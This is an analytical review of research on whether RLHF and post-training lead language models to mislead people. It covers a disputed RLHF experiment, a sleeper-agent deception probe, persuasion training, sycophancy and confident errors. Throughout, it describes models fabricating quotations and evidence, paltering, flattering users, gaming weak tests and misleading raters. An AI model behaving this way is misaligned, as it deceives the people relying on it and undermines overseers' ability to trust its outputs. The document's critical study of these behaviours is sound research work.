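Wen and colleagues counted only two of these features. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that do one job) and higher cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a program). For the other features, they rely on selected examples and evaluators' comments. They give no figures for how often each model invented evidence, contradicted itself or committed a subtle fallacy, so readers cannot tell whether training made fabrication more common or only more skilful.

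### The probe that did not detect the errors

Wen and colleagues tested whether a trained model's internal activations could reveal that it was hiding something. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads those activations. They took the method from researchers at Anthropic, who had used it on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The method needs only two training examples, in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful and answers yes in one and no in the other. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, and the probe scores a new output by how far its activations lie along that direction.

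On the sleeper agent, the original probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning it would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair of one flawed and one sound program 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues replaced the direction with a small neural network and tried many settings, but even the best score was little better than guessing on the model they had trained with RLHF.

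They conclude that methods tested on deliberately deceptive models may fail on errors that arise by accident. That is fair, but a simpler explanation is possible. A sleeper agent has learned to behave differently when the trigger is present, so its activations contain a clear signal that a probe can find. A model that has not detected the error in its program may have no such signal.

A probe can also flag deceptive outputs by detecting something other than deception. In *Position*, a paper about standards of evidence in research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two published deception probes on honest outputs that merely resembled deception, such as sarcasm or the translation of a deceptive line, and the probes often flagged them. They recommend checking any such probe against statements that are false without being deceptive, including ordinary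 hallucinations. Whether or not the probe flagged the errors in Wen and colleagues' experiment, the result would not show whether the model knew they were wrong.

### What the code had done

Wen and colleagues presented their paper at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged it at the same conference a year later in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the experiment, and started by using the released code to rerun the reading task with the general reward model. Their first run matched the original, with reward rising during training and accuracy falling slightly.

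Then they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, always "A" in some runs and always "B" in others. The released starting model was already biased this way, answering "B" to 88.5% of questions. Wen and colleagues had not known about this bias. If the correct answers are evenly split, a model that nearly always answers "B" will be right about half the time, whatever the passage contains.

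Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to the length of the stories, which the training code cut after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of an average passage. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 can handle only 4,096 tokens, but the code kept about an eighth of that. They asked GPT-4o whether each shortened story still had enough information to settle the question, and it judged that about 86–88% did not. GPT-4o is an imperfect judge, though it chose the right answer more than 90% of the time when given the full stories.

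The reward models had even less information, because the code never gave them the story. Their only inputs were the question, the two options and the argument being scored. Without the story, a reward model can't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one, and can only reward arguments that sound like the ones people had approved.

Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither of these choices. An appendix table does omit the story from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the inputs of the language model, which saw the beginning of the story. A reader could therefore hardly have worked out the actual arrangement.

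The evaluators had the whole passage and three minutes, enough time to search for a suspicious quotation or to read about a fifth of the text at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute. They were still misled, even though they were better placed to catch a fabrication than the reward model that had shaped it.

### The corrected rerun

Chandna and colleagues then made three changes. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can read 128,000 tokens. They also told the model to reason before answering, whereas the original prompt had asked for the answer before the argument.

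Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from roughly 52% to 50%. The model also stopped favouring one letter.

The new prompts also strengthened the rater by describing a system that checks whether each quotation matches the story, and by instructing the reward model not to trust quotations that don't. Fabricating quotations had been one of the trained model's most effective tactics, so this change alone could have made a large difference.

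In a further run, the researchers kept the new model and prompts but again gave the language model the short stories and the reward model no story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement required the full story. But the fall in accuracy did not return, which means the newer model or the new prompts had already removed it. The researchers did not test those two changes separately. Each full run used eight large graphics processors for about three days, and they had an academic budget.

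Chandna and colleagues define "reward hacking" as reward rising while accuracy falls, and by that definition it disappeared in both corrected runs. But Wen and colleagues' central finding was about false approval, which can rise while accuracy improves, as it did in the worked example of the reweighting formula. The corrected model got 28% of its answers wrong. Nobody showed those wrong answers to human evaluators, so it is unknown whether they were more or less convincing than the starting model's errors.

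Another limitation is that the re-examination reran only the general reward model. Chandna and colleagues expect the task-specific one to have the same problem, since it had no access to the stories either, but they did not retrain it.

The programming result is largely untested. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. That limit could encourage a model to write dense code with fewer helper functions, which would also be harder for people to read. It is therefore a rival explanation for the two features that Wen and colleagues counted. It is less clear how the limit could explain why wrong programs passed the evaluators' tests, when the reward required passing only two easy ones. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws accounted for most of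 the programming effect.

They also accept the general argument that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. But they argue that this experiment gives little information about how strong the incentive is in standard RLHF, and that its reported effects are probably inflated.

### The original authors' reply

The original authors responded in the version posted in December 2025. They describe the experiment as a "model organism", a system built with a known flaw so that researchers can study what follows from it. On this view, they intended the flaws in the reward models but not the deception of human evaluators. They had not prompted the model to deceive, shown it examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception, and they argue that a hackable reward does not by itself make the resulting behaviour intentional.

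They say that popular reinforcement learning software commonly truncates inputs. They concede that the leading laboratories may be able to afford training on long texts, but say that many other companies can't. They say they left out the stories to imitate a real limitation, because people with little time cannot check every answer against a long document. Earlier studies of debate had also withheld the passage from the judges.

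This second argument has some force, because the approval account requires a rater who can't check an answer, and withholding the story is one way to create such a rater. The comparison with the debate studies is weaker because, as Chandna and colleagues point out, judges in that earlier work had help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations.

The reply gives a weaker justification for cutting the story shown to the language model. Overworked raters are a realistic problem, but a developer who wants correct answers about a passage would normally give the model the full passage. Limited computing power may explain the cut, but the result still isn't evidence about models that have the information they need.

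The original paper had also claimed to study a standard pipeline and to avoid rewards designed for hacking. "Model organism" is a more modest description and fits the experiment better. The human data remain informative even if the training was unusual, because people did approve the trained model's wrong answers more often.

### Ignorance and approval in the same error

In the first version of the reading task, the model usually could not have determined the answer because the relevant part of the story was missing from its input, so its errors were ignorance errors. The reward model could not determine the answer either, so it gave higher scores to whichever argument sounded best. The invented statistics about Australia belong in the cell of the two-by-two grid where the model lacks the knowledge and optimizing for approval makes the error more likely.

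Gupta and colleagues, including Fluri, warn that outputs which look deceptive may reflect gaps in knowledge, and they ask researchers to design experiments that can separate the two. Here, researchers would need to vary what the model is given separately from what the reward model is given. Chandna and colleagues gave the story to both or to neither. If the correctness-reward run in the original experiment used the same shortened stories, it comes close to pairing a fully informed rater with a poorly informed model. That run produced far fewer misleading errors. Neither team trained a model that had the whole story using a reward model that didn't. That experiment would best test whether training for approval can lead a model to argue for a wrong answer when it has the information to find the right one.

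The programming task comes somewhat closer. About two thirds of the problem descriptions were complete, and training on correctness produced more correct programs, so the starting model could learn to do better. A stricter reward would therefore have prevented at least some of the errors made under the two-test reward, as the counterfactual definition of an approval-optimized error requires.

The reading result is evidence against the idea that ignorance produces random or hedged mistakes. The starting model had not yet received any reward and usually lacked the information it needed, but it chose "B" nearly nine times in ten and wrote an argument for it. After training, its arguments were more coherent, but it had no more information about the end of the story.

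The experiment provides little evidence about confident tone. Wen and colleagues recorded how confident the evaluators were, but not how confident the model sounded. After RLHF, evaluators more often approved wrong answers with complete certainty. In the published examples, the outputs from before and after RLHF both open with "I think Answer A is right" or "I think Answer B is right", so a researcher who counted "I think" as a hedge would class even the invented statistics as hedged. The experiment also does not test resistance to correction, because evaluators judged a single output and never replied to the model.

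The experiment supports plausibility and persuasive justification more directly. The reading comparison was restricted to shared errors, so the wrong answer was the same before and after training and only the argument changed. Even so, people had already approved 41–47% of the starting model's wrong answers. If a wrong answer is equally likely to come from the starting model or from the one trained with the task-specific reward, an evaluator's approval raises the probability that it came from the trained model from 50% to only about 61%, or 0.651/(0.651 + 0.410). The figure is 60% for the general reward model and 62% for programming. If the original effects are inflated, as Chandna and colleagues believe, approval would shift the odds even less.

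## Other experiments that change the reward or the supervisor

Wen and colleagues' results come from one disputed training pipeline, but other groups have tested the approval account with different models, tasks and rewards. The most informative experiments train two copies of one model, with only the reward rule differing between them. Rare facts, hard questions and gaps left by pretraining affect both copies equally, so a systematic difference between their errors must come from the reward.

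Comparing one model before and after training gives weaker evidence, because the model also practices the task and adapts to the prompt format. Most of the experiments below rely on this comparison at some point.

### Rewarding customer satisfaction

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech produced without regard for whether it is true. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this indifference in language models before and after RLHF. In their main experiment, an assistant helps a shopper choose among three products. The assistant has a table of the products' features, such as 5G support, while the shopper sees only the prices.

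The researchers made three versions of each of the 1,200 scenarios, for a total of 3,600. In one version, the table listed the cheapest product as having the feature the shopper wanted. In another, it listed the product as lacking the feature, and in the third, it left the entry blank. A second language model then classified what the assistant had claimed about the feature. The results for Llama 3 8B, before and after RLHF for the shopper's immediate satisfaction, were as follows.

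| What the table shows | Assistant claims the product has the feature | Assistant treats it as unknown | Assistant claims the product lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% to 97.8% | 8.8% to 1.0% | 3.7% to 1.2% |
| No entry | 20.9% to 84.5% | 62.3% to 9.7% | 16.8% to 5.8% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% to 67.9% | 26.3% to 6.3% | 61.9% to 25.8% |

The dispute over Wen and colleagues' reading task lacks an experiment in which the model has the information and the rater doesn't. The experiment in the bottom row is close to that. The assistant's prompt contained the right answer, but after training the assistant contradicted it about two thirds of the time, so missing knowledge can't explain those errors.

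The middle row is relevant to confident tone. Before RLHF, when the model had no information, it usually answered that it had none, which is close to what the proposed diagnosis predicts for ignorance. After RLHF, it rarely did so and mostly gave a false assurance instead.

Liang and colleagues conclude that training amplified deception more when the truth was unknown than when it was known and unwelcome. The odds of a false positive claim support this, growing about 21-fold when the truth was unknown and 16-fold when it was unwelcome. But the rate of such claims grew more when the truth was unwelcome, almost sixfold compared with fourfold.

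They also define a "Bullshit Index" for the gap between what a model believes and what it claims. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to a statement being true, and let y be 1 if it claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims it is false. The index is 1 − |r|, where

r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ · √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, μ₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. This r is an ordinary correlation in which one variable, the claim, takes only two values.

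Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true, r is about 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it claims that the first and third are true, r is 0.14 and the index is 0.86. A model that claimed that only the last two are true would also score 0.01, because a consistent liar's claims depend on its beliefs as closely as an honest speaker's do. Its r would be negative, however, which distinguishes it from an honest model.

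RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The researchers interpret this as a loss of commitment to the truth, and think the model's beliefs stayed largely intact. That interpretation depends on their measure of belief, which was the probability of the first token of the model's reply to a multiple-choice question. A model's index could also be high because of ignorance. If the model has no information about any product, it may give every statement much the same probability, which leaves little variation in belief for its claims to follow.

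Training also changed the style of the replies. In the shopping scenarios, unverified claims rose by 55.6%, "paltering" (using true statements to mislead) by 57.8%, and "weasel words" (vague qualifiers such as "may" or "studies suggest") by 26.8%. Many of these qualifiers would count as hedges, so approval training can produce both flat assertions and hedged ones. These style figures are less reliable than those in the table, because people who labelled the same texts agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

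Paltering also did the most damage. Its estimated effect on the value shoppers got from their decisions went from −0.49 before RLHF to −0.89 after. Counting wrong outputs would miss most of this harm, since each statement is literally true.

The experiment's main weakness is that it lacks a second arm, with a copy of the model trained for shoppers who could see the table. Comparing the two arms would have shown how much of the change came from the shoppers being unable to see it.

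### Rewarding persuasion

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used a reward with no term for truth. They built a game from the records of trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model plays the prosecutor and has a fixed list of evidence. Another plays the juror and reports its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward is the juror's final probability minus the initial one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

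Fabrication is easier to identify with a fixed list of evidence than in an open debate, because any evidence the prosecutor offers from outside the list is made up. The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 1,121 cases and tested them on another 100. Against a stubborn juror, who starts at a probability of 0.1, training raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Fabrication also increased in two games outside the training set, one in which a seller persuades a buyer to view a house and one in which a nutritionist advises a patient.

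No one had asked the model to invent evidence. To find out why it did, Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 games and measured how strongly each of 42 persuasive strategies was associated with the juror's final belief, controlling for the case, prompt and model. False information and misrepresentation were among the strategies with the strongest association, as was "belief coercion", which means pressing the juror to change its mind, as in "I urge you to update your belief". Logical argument also did well. The model was rewarded for honest and dishonest strategies alike, so the reward did not steer it towards the honest ones.

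A fabricated claim could be a deliberate lie or a hallucination that the model mistakes for real evidence. To find out which, the researchers collected 100 fabrications each from the start, middle and end of training and asked the models whether each claim was true. One claim, from a case about a killing in Hammersmith during a ghost panic in 1804, was that nobody had reported a phantom that night. Later versions of the models accepted more of the same false claims than earlier ones did. All versions judged the claims less accurately when the question interrupted the trial than when it was asked outside it.

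Persuasion training may therefore have made the models worse at recognising claims they had invented. If so, an error that began as an effect of the reward would gradually become an ignorance error as well. But every claim in this test was false, so a model that had only become more likely to answer "true" would have failed in the same way, even if it could still tell true claims from false ones as well as before.

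Two further training runs help separate the effect of what the models know from the effect of what they are rewarded for. In the first, the researchers kept the persuasion reward and also trained the models to detect fabrications, using true and false statements matched for length and style. Detection became almost perfect, but the models used about as many dishonest and coercive strategies as before. In the second, the researchers subtracted 0.3 points for each such strategy that an auditing model found. A stubborn juror's belief can rise by at most 0.9, so three penalties cancel the largest possible gain. Use of these strategies fell by more than half in both models, although the models hardly got better at detecting fabrications. Their arguments also became much less persuasive than in the unpenalised runs.

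This is good evidence that the reward was maintaining the behaviour, since teaching the models what was false did not stop it and changing the reward largely did. However, the penalty worked better against coercion than against distortion. The penalised runs also lasted twice as long as the original ones and used a more detailed prompt, so the comparison is not exact.

The experiment also involved no people. A single Qwen model both played the juror and audited the arguments, and human readers may resist claims that swayed this juror. A prosecutor's job is to argue one side, which differs from an assistant's task of answering a factual question.

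### A faulty checker without a human rater

In principle, a reward can reinforce mistakes even without a human rater or a model of one. In RLVR for programming, weak tests let some wrong programs earn reward. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of the same model on 250 small Python tasks. One copy earned reward by passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other by passing a separate collection of about 105 per task. Both copies used the same settings, and Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

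Zhang also preregistered the main analysis, fixing the hypotheses and thresholds before the results came in. This makes Zhang's experiment the cleanest reward intervention so far. However, the models have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and each run lasted only 400 steps.

The weak tests did reward errors. On tasks that Zhang had flagged in advance as having leaky tests, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the larger collection of tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Defective tests in the larger collection caused some of those failures. Zhang therefore audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger collection in the main experiment and confirmed that 47.57% of them were wrong. The figure was 68.84% in an earlier version of the audit and fell as the rules for excusing a program became more generous.

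Yet the faulty reward did little measurable damage. On tasks outside the training set, the model trained on the stricter tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher, and the plausible range for the gap stayed below 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow during training. When Zhang filtered untrained models' programs through the weak tests, 9 of 11 recurrent errors appeared at least as often as they did after training.

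Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected errors the model was already making and did not teach it new ones. The training method helps explain why. It generates eight programs for each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a correct program and a wrong one both pass, they get the same reinforcement. Training reinforces only wrong programs when every passing program in the group is wrong, which happened in 11.9% of groups with at least one pass.

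The reweighting formula also predicts a flat share of wrong programs among those that pass the tests, because answers with equal rewards keep their ratio. Wrong programs that pass can still become more common, since the number of passing programs can grow while the share stays flat. The score on new tasks would not reveal a change in the type of error either. It counts correct programs, so it would stay the same if the model replaced obviously broken programs with wrong ones that pass three tests, which is the effect that approval is supposed to have.

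Other evidence suggests that persistent false passes can do more harm. Zhang cites controlled arithmetic experiments in which Egashira and colleagues (2026) added systematic errors to the checker. The results ranged from disappointing plateaus to collapse. Random errors were less harmful, presumably because they average out, whereas a test that wrongly passes a program rewards it every time.

Zhang's result is a reason not to read too much into a grader's approval, because a wrong program can receive full marks throughout training and still come from the base model.

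### Where the errors fall

All the markers so far concern how a wrong answer sounds or how a conversation about it goes. Another possible marker is where errors occur relative to what the supervisor knows. If errors come from optimizing for approval, they should be more common on questions the supervisor can't judge, including ones the model knows enough to answer. Errors from ignorance should occur where the model lacks knowledge. This marker doesn't require judging tone, but it does require measuring the supervisor's knowledge on each question.

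Experiments on weak-to-strong training provide such a measure because the supervisor is a model. A weak model labels the data, and a stronger one learns from those labels. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained models this way to pick the less harmful of two replies. Their weak supervisors came from the GPT-2 family, and the strong models included larger GPT-2 models, OPT and Mistral 7B. To test what each model knew, they trained a separate copy on human labels and counted a comparison as known if the copy gave the right reply a probability of at least 0.75.

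The researchers then trained two versions of the strong model with different rewards. One learned only from the weak model's labels. The other also had a competing goal, either a direct reward for harmful choices or extra training on helpfulness. The researchers then took the comparisons that the first version got right and the second got wrong. The "deception score" is the share of these comparisons that the strong model knew and the weak model didn't.

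When the strong model was a reward model, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some were above 0.5. They rose as the strong model became more capable and fell as the supervisor became more capable. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when the strong model learned only which reply the supervisor preferred, and not how confident the supervisor was.

Yang and colleagues treat any score above zero as a sign of deception, because a well-behaved model should give up this knowledge last. This threshold is very low. If only the strong model knows the answer to 30% of all comparisons, errors scattered at random would produce a score of 0.30. They checked for this with one supervisor, GPT-2 XL, and found that the score grew faster than the share of such comparisons, so chance alone does not explain the trend.

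The strong model may still not be deliberately exploiting its supervisor's ignorance. Where the weak model is unsure, its labels are close to even or unreliable, so they do little to counteract a competing reward. Errors would then be concentrated where the supervisor is ignorant, even if the strong model could not identify those areas. The result of one attempted remedy fits this explanation. Training only on labels that were both correct and confident removes supervision where the weak model is unsure, and it did not lower the score. Adding a model of intermediate ability between the two did lower it somewhat.

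Yang and colleagues also found the pattern when there was no competing goal. But they caution that a weak supervisor gives more wrong labels on questions it doesn't understand, and they could not separate the effect of learning those labels from deception. The same problem would arise with human raters, because a model that learned their mistaken judgements would make errors on questions the raters don't understand, even without deception.

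Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, narrowed the measure to deal with part of this problem. Let C_s and C_w be the confidence of the strong and weak models in the reply that people preferred, so that a value below 0.5 means choosing the wrong one. The blind-spot measure is the share of the strong model's errors for which

C_s < 0.5 − τ and |C_w − 0.5| < τ.

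With τ = 0.25, the strong model must give the right reply a confidence below 0.25 while the weak model's confidence lies between 0.25 and 0.75. This excludes confident mistakes that the two models share. Confidence is the difference in the probabilities of two replies, converted to a number between 0 and 1, and does not measure how assertive the wording is.

The researchers trained Llama models in four ways on two sets of human preferences. They trained the weak model on these preferences with either SFT or RLHF. They then trained the strong model on the weak model's labels, using either SFT on the replies labeled as better or reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which replaces the human rater with a model.

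| Training of weak model, then strong model | Blind-spot measure, PKU-SafeRLHF | Blind-spot measure, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then SFT | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| SFT, then RLAIF | 0.019 | 0.162 |
| RLHF, then SFT | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| RLHF, then RLAIF | 0.457 | 0.073 |

Reinforcement learning gave a higher value than imitation in all four comparisons that held the weak model and dataset constant. The approval account predicts this direction, but the two methods differ in more than their reward. The weak model's training also mattered, since the worst combination on one dataset was not the worst on the other.

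Osooli and colleagues instead emphasise that the measure rose with the variance of the strong model's confidence. The rank correlation was 0.929 across the eight settings, and 0.893 without the most extreme one. They propose this variance as an early warning, but describe the evidence as exploratory because there are so few settings.

Some of this correlation is built into the definition, because an error counts only if the strong model's confidence falls below 0.25. In the setting with the lowest measure, the variance was 0.0138, a standard deviation of about 0.12. If the scores centre on 0.5, a confidence below 0.25 is more than two standard deviations away and therefore rare. In the setting with the highest measure, the standard deviation was about 0.30, so the same cutoff is less than one standard deviation away. A model with more spread-out scores is more likely to be confidently wrong,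 whether inside or outside the blind spot.

The measure also needs a baseline, because if the weak model is unsure about nearly everything, nearly every confident error will count as a blind-spot error. A more informative measure would use only questions on which the strong model has shown the relevant knowledge, and compare its error rate on those the supervisor can't judge with its error rate on those the supervisor can.

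Researchers could also do this with people. They could ask a panel of raters the questions before showing them any answers, then compare a trained model's error rates on the questions the raters got right and the ones they got wrong. They would still need to compare that model with one trained by better-informed raters, because the questions the panel got wrong may also be rare in the model's corpus, and the model may miss them out of ignorance.

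### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known case from a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI gave two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on April 29, according to a copy on the company's community forum. OpenAI blamed the behaviour on paying too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

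The second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2 and described the training changes. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift.

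The approval account would predict most of this. OpenAI also reported that it released the update partly because a small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it, although some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

A withdrawn update is much weaker evidence about cause than an experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and how fresh its data were, and it described its diagnosis as an early assessment. Going back to the previous version removed all of these changes, so the return to normal behaviour can't show which one was responsible. To isolate the effect of the thumbs-up reward, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without it and compare the two, and neither statement mentions such a comparison.

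Calling the behaviour sycophancy can also make its cause look more settled than it is. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses "AI sycophancy" for a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval, so anyone who calls the update sycophantic in that sense has already attributed its behaviour to the pursuit of approval. Users could observe only that the model agreed with them too readily. Neither statement gives factual error rates from before and after the update, so the episode doesn't show whether the extra reward made the model wrong more often or changed how its wrong answers looked.

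## Comparisons of models before and after post-training

Researchers outside a company can't retrain its commercial model with one reward removed, but they can put the same questions to the checkpoints, or copies of a model, that some developers of open models publish after each training stage. A model's checkpoints all come from one base model, so they share its corpus and most of the gaps in its knowledge. If wrong answers become more confident from one checkpoint to the next, missing facts alone can't explain the change.

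The reward may not explain a difference between checkpoints, because each training stage also brings new examples and a new objective. The label "preference training" can also mislead, because nobody has to read the answers to decide which is preferred. The DPO stage of Olmo 3 includes 125,000 pairs in which the preferred answer comes from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at this stage and stayed high after RLVR. Training on the pairs chosen by model size alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on the judged pairs. The larger Qwen model may have learned this behavior from raters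 during its own training, but comparing Olmo checkpoints can't show whether it did.

### Confident errors on factual questions

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared base and post-trained versions of five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They asked each version 12,509 short factual questions from PopQA and 9,758 from TriviaQA, a set written by trivia enthusiasts. The models always chose the most probable next token.

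The researchers measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens, and counted an answer as confident if this mean was at least 0.95. A three-token name counted as confident therefore has a total probability of at least 0.95³, or about 0.86.

| Model | Accuracy, base to post-trained | Confident errors | Increase | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
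| Mistral 7B | 52.3% to 41.6% | 97 to 1,366 | 14.1 times | 3.9% to 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9% to 37.9% | 50 to 1,768 | 35.4 times | 2.6% to 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% to 45.6% | 38 to 596 | 15.7 times | 2.6% to 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7% to 47.6% | 56 to 560 | 10.0 times | 3.2% to 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.0% to 43.4% | 104 to 2,061 | 19.8 times | 3.7% to 23.5% |

The last column is calculated from the paper's counts. Answers with a confidence of 0.95 or more should be wrong at most about 5% of the time. The base models met that standard, but the post-trained models were wrong far more often. The post-trained models also gave two to four times as many confident answers as the base models, most of them correct. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 98.6% as real mistakes.

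The post-trained models were less accurate, but that explains little of the increase in confident errors, since their total errors rose by only 14–24%. The fall in accuracy is also uncertain, because a breakdown by question set in the paper's appendix shows post-trained Mistral 7B doing better than its base version on both PopQA (38.2% against 28.5%) and TriviaQA (59.6% against 45.1%). The breakdown also gives different counts of confident errors, rising from 63 to 1,630 rather than from 97 to 1,366. Both sets of counts show a large increase, so the direction of the change is more certain than its exact size.

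Post-trained models usually receive questions in a chat format, which might raise their confidence. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving three post-trained models a question without chat markup.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, plain question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the chat format, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes in the models' weights account for most of the increase. Their counts don't support that, because removing the format eliminated 49% of the increase for Mistral, 66% for Qwen and 85% for Llama. The prompts also differed, since the base models saw an instruction and two solved examples while the post-trained models saw only the question. Still,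 a model learns how to respond to a chat format during post-training, so training also contributes to the part of the increase that depends on the format.

### Sharper probabilities and repeated answers

A model's probabilities can become more extreme while it still favours the same answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that an RLHF model looked very badly calibrated, but that one temperature adjustment largely fixed this on several tasks. The adjustment divides the model's log-probabilities by a constant, here 2.5, and rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to one. For example, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 for two candidate answers become about 0.76 and 0.24.

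Suppose that training does the reverse to a well-calibrated base model. Answers that had a probability of 0.76, and were wrong 24% of the time, would have a probability of 0.95 and still be wrong 24% of the time. That error rate is close to the figure for three of the five post-trained models. This simplified example shows how confident errors can become more common even though the model makes the same mistakes as before.

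The assumption that the base model is well calibrated is reasonable for short answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that nearly all the base models it tested were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with under a billion parameters. It also found that post-training could break this calibration and make models overconfident. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems before answering were also badly calibrated, but they were underconfident.

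Huang and colleagues also checked whether confident errors recur. They took a sample of these errors from two post-trained models and drew ten new answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7. The same wrong answer came back 68.4% of the time for Mistral 7B and 72.3% for Qwen3 8B, while the right answer appeared only 7.1% and 5.9% of the time, respectively. The researchers had selected these errors for their high probability, so the repetition is unsurprising. The published resampling figures cover only post-trained models, so they can't show that post-training made errors more repeatable.

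Semantic entropy, a common way of detecting errors, works less well when a model keeps giving the same answer. It measures how widely a model's repeated answers vary in meaning, on the theory that they will vary more when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for post-trained ones, barely better than guessing. Among answers above the 0.95 threshold, however, the remaining spread in the final token probabilities still partly separated right from wrong, with an AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral and 0.73 for Qwen.

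Many of the confident errors also look like ignorance errors. They were most common for fairly obscure subjects. On PopQA, the first token of the right answer typically ranked 42nd among Mistral's candidates and 16th among Qwen's, and on TriviaQA it typically ranked 6th and 5th. Post-training seems to have made the models more confident in guesses about facts they had barely learned.

### Where in training the confidence rises

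The Allen Institute for AI has published a checkpoint of Llama 3.1 8B after each stage of its Tülu 3 training. Huang and colleagues asked each checkpoint all 22,267 questions. The answers were about the same length at every stage, so length doesn't distort this comparison much.

| Checkpoint | Confident errors | Confident correct answers, as a share of all questions | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
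|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| After SFT | 258 | 13.3% | 8.0% |
| After DPO | 621 | 21.3% | 11.6% |
| After RLVR | 852 | 24.6% | 13.5% |

DPO added 363 of the 789 additional confident errors, more than any other stage. But SFT and RLVR, which don't use raters' preferences, together added more than half. The RLVR stage matters most for the approval account, because confident errors rose by another 37% with no human rater to persuade.

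This doesn't rule out an influence from raters. RLVR started from the DPO checkpoint and may have strengthened habits the model learned during DPO. SFT can also pass on raters' preferences indirectly if its example answers come from a model that raters helped to train. But a rise in confident errors after post-training doesn't by itself show that anyone approved of them.

A second sequence shows how much the measure depends on wording. Mistral 7B made 186 confident errors as a base model, 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO. After SFT, it answered in full sentences of about 11 tokens, which contain many words that the model could have chosen differently, and this lowers the average probability. At a lower threshold of 0.80, the SFT version made more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341.

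Huang and colleagues blame preference training that has no upper limit, combined with raters' taste for assertive answers. The DPO loss for a pair of answers is −log σ(βΔ), where Δ is how much training has raised the preferred answer's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. Pushing the two answers further apart always lowers the loss a little more, even if the model has no information that would help it tell which is right.

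One experiment compared ordinary DPO with a version that caps the gap, using each to further train post-trained Mistral 7B. With ordinary DPO, the model made 1,630 confident errors after one pass through the data and 2,409 after eight, while its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. With the cap, it made 1,591 confident errors after one pass and 1,559 after eight, and its accuracy stayed at 47.6%.

Comparing the two runs gives better causal evidence than comparing checkpoints, because the runs differed only in the objective. It also separates the effect of optimization strength from that of raters' preferences, which were the same in both runs. However, the cap removed only 2.4% of confident errors after one pass, so it matters mainly when developers train for much longer.

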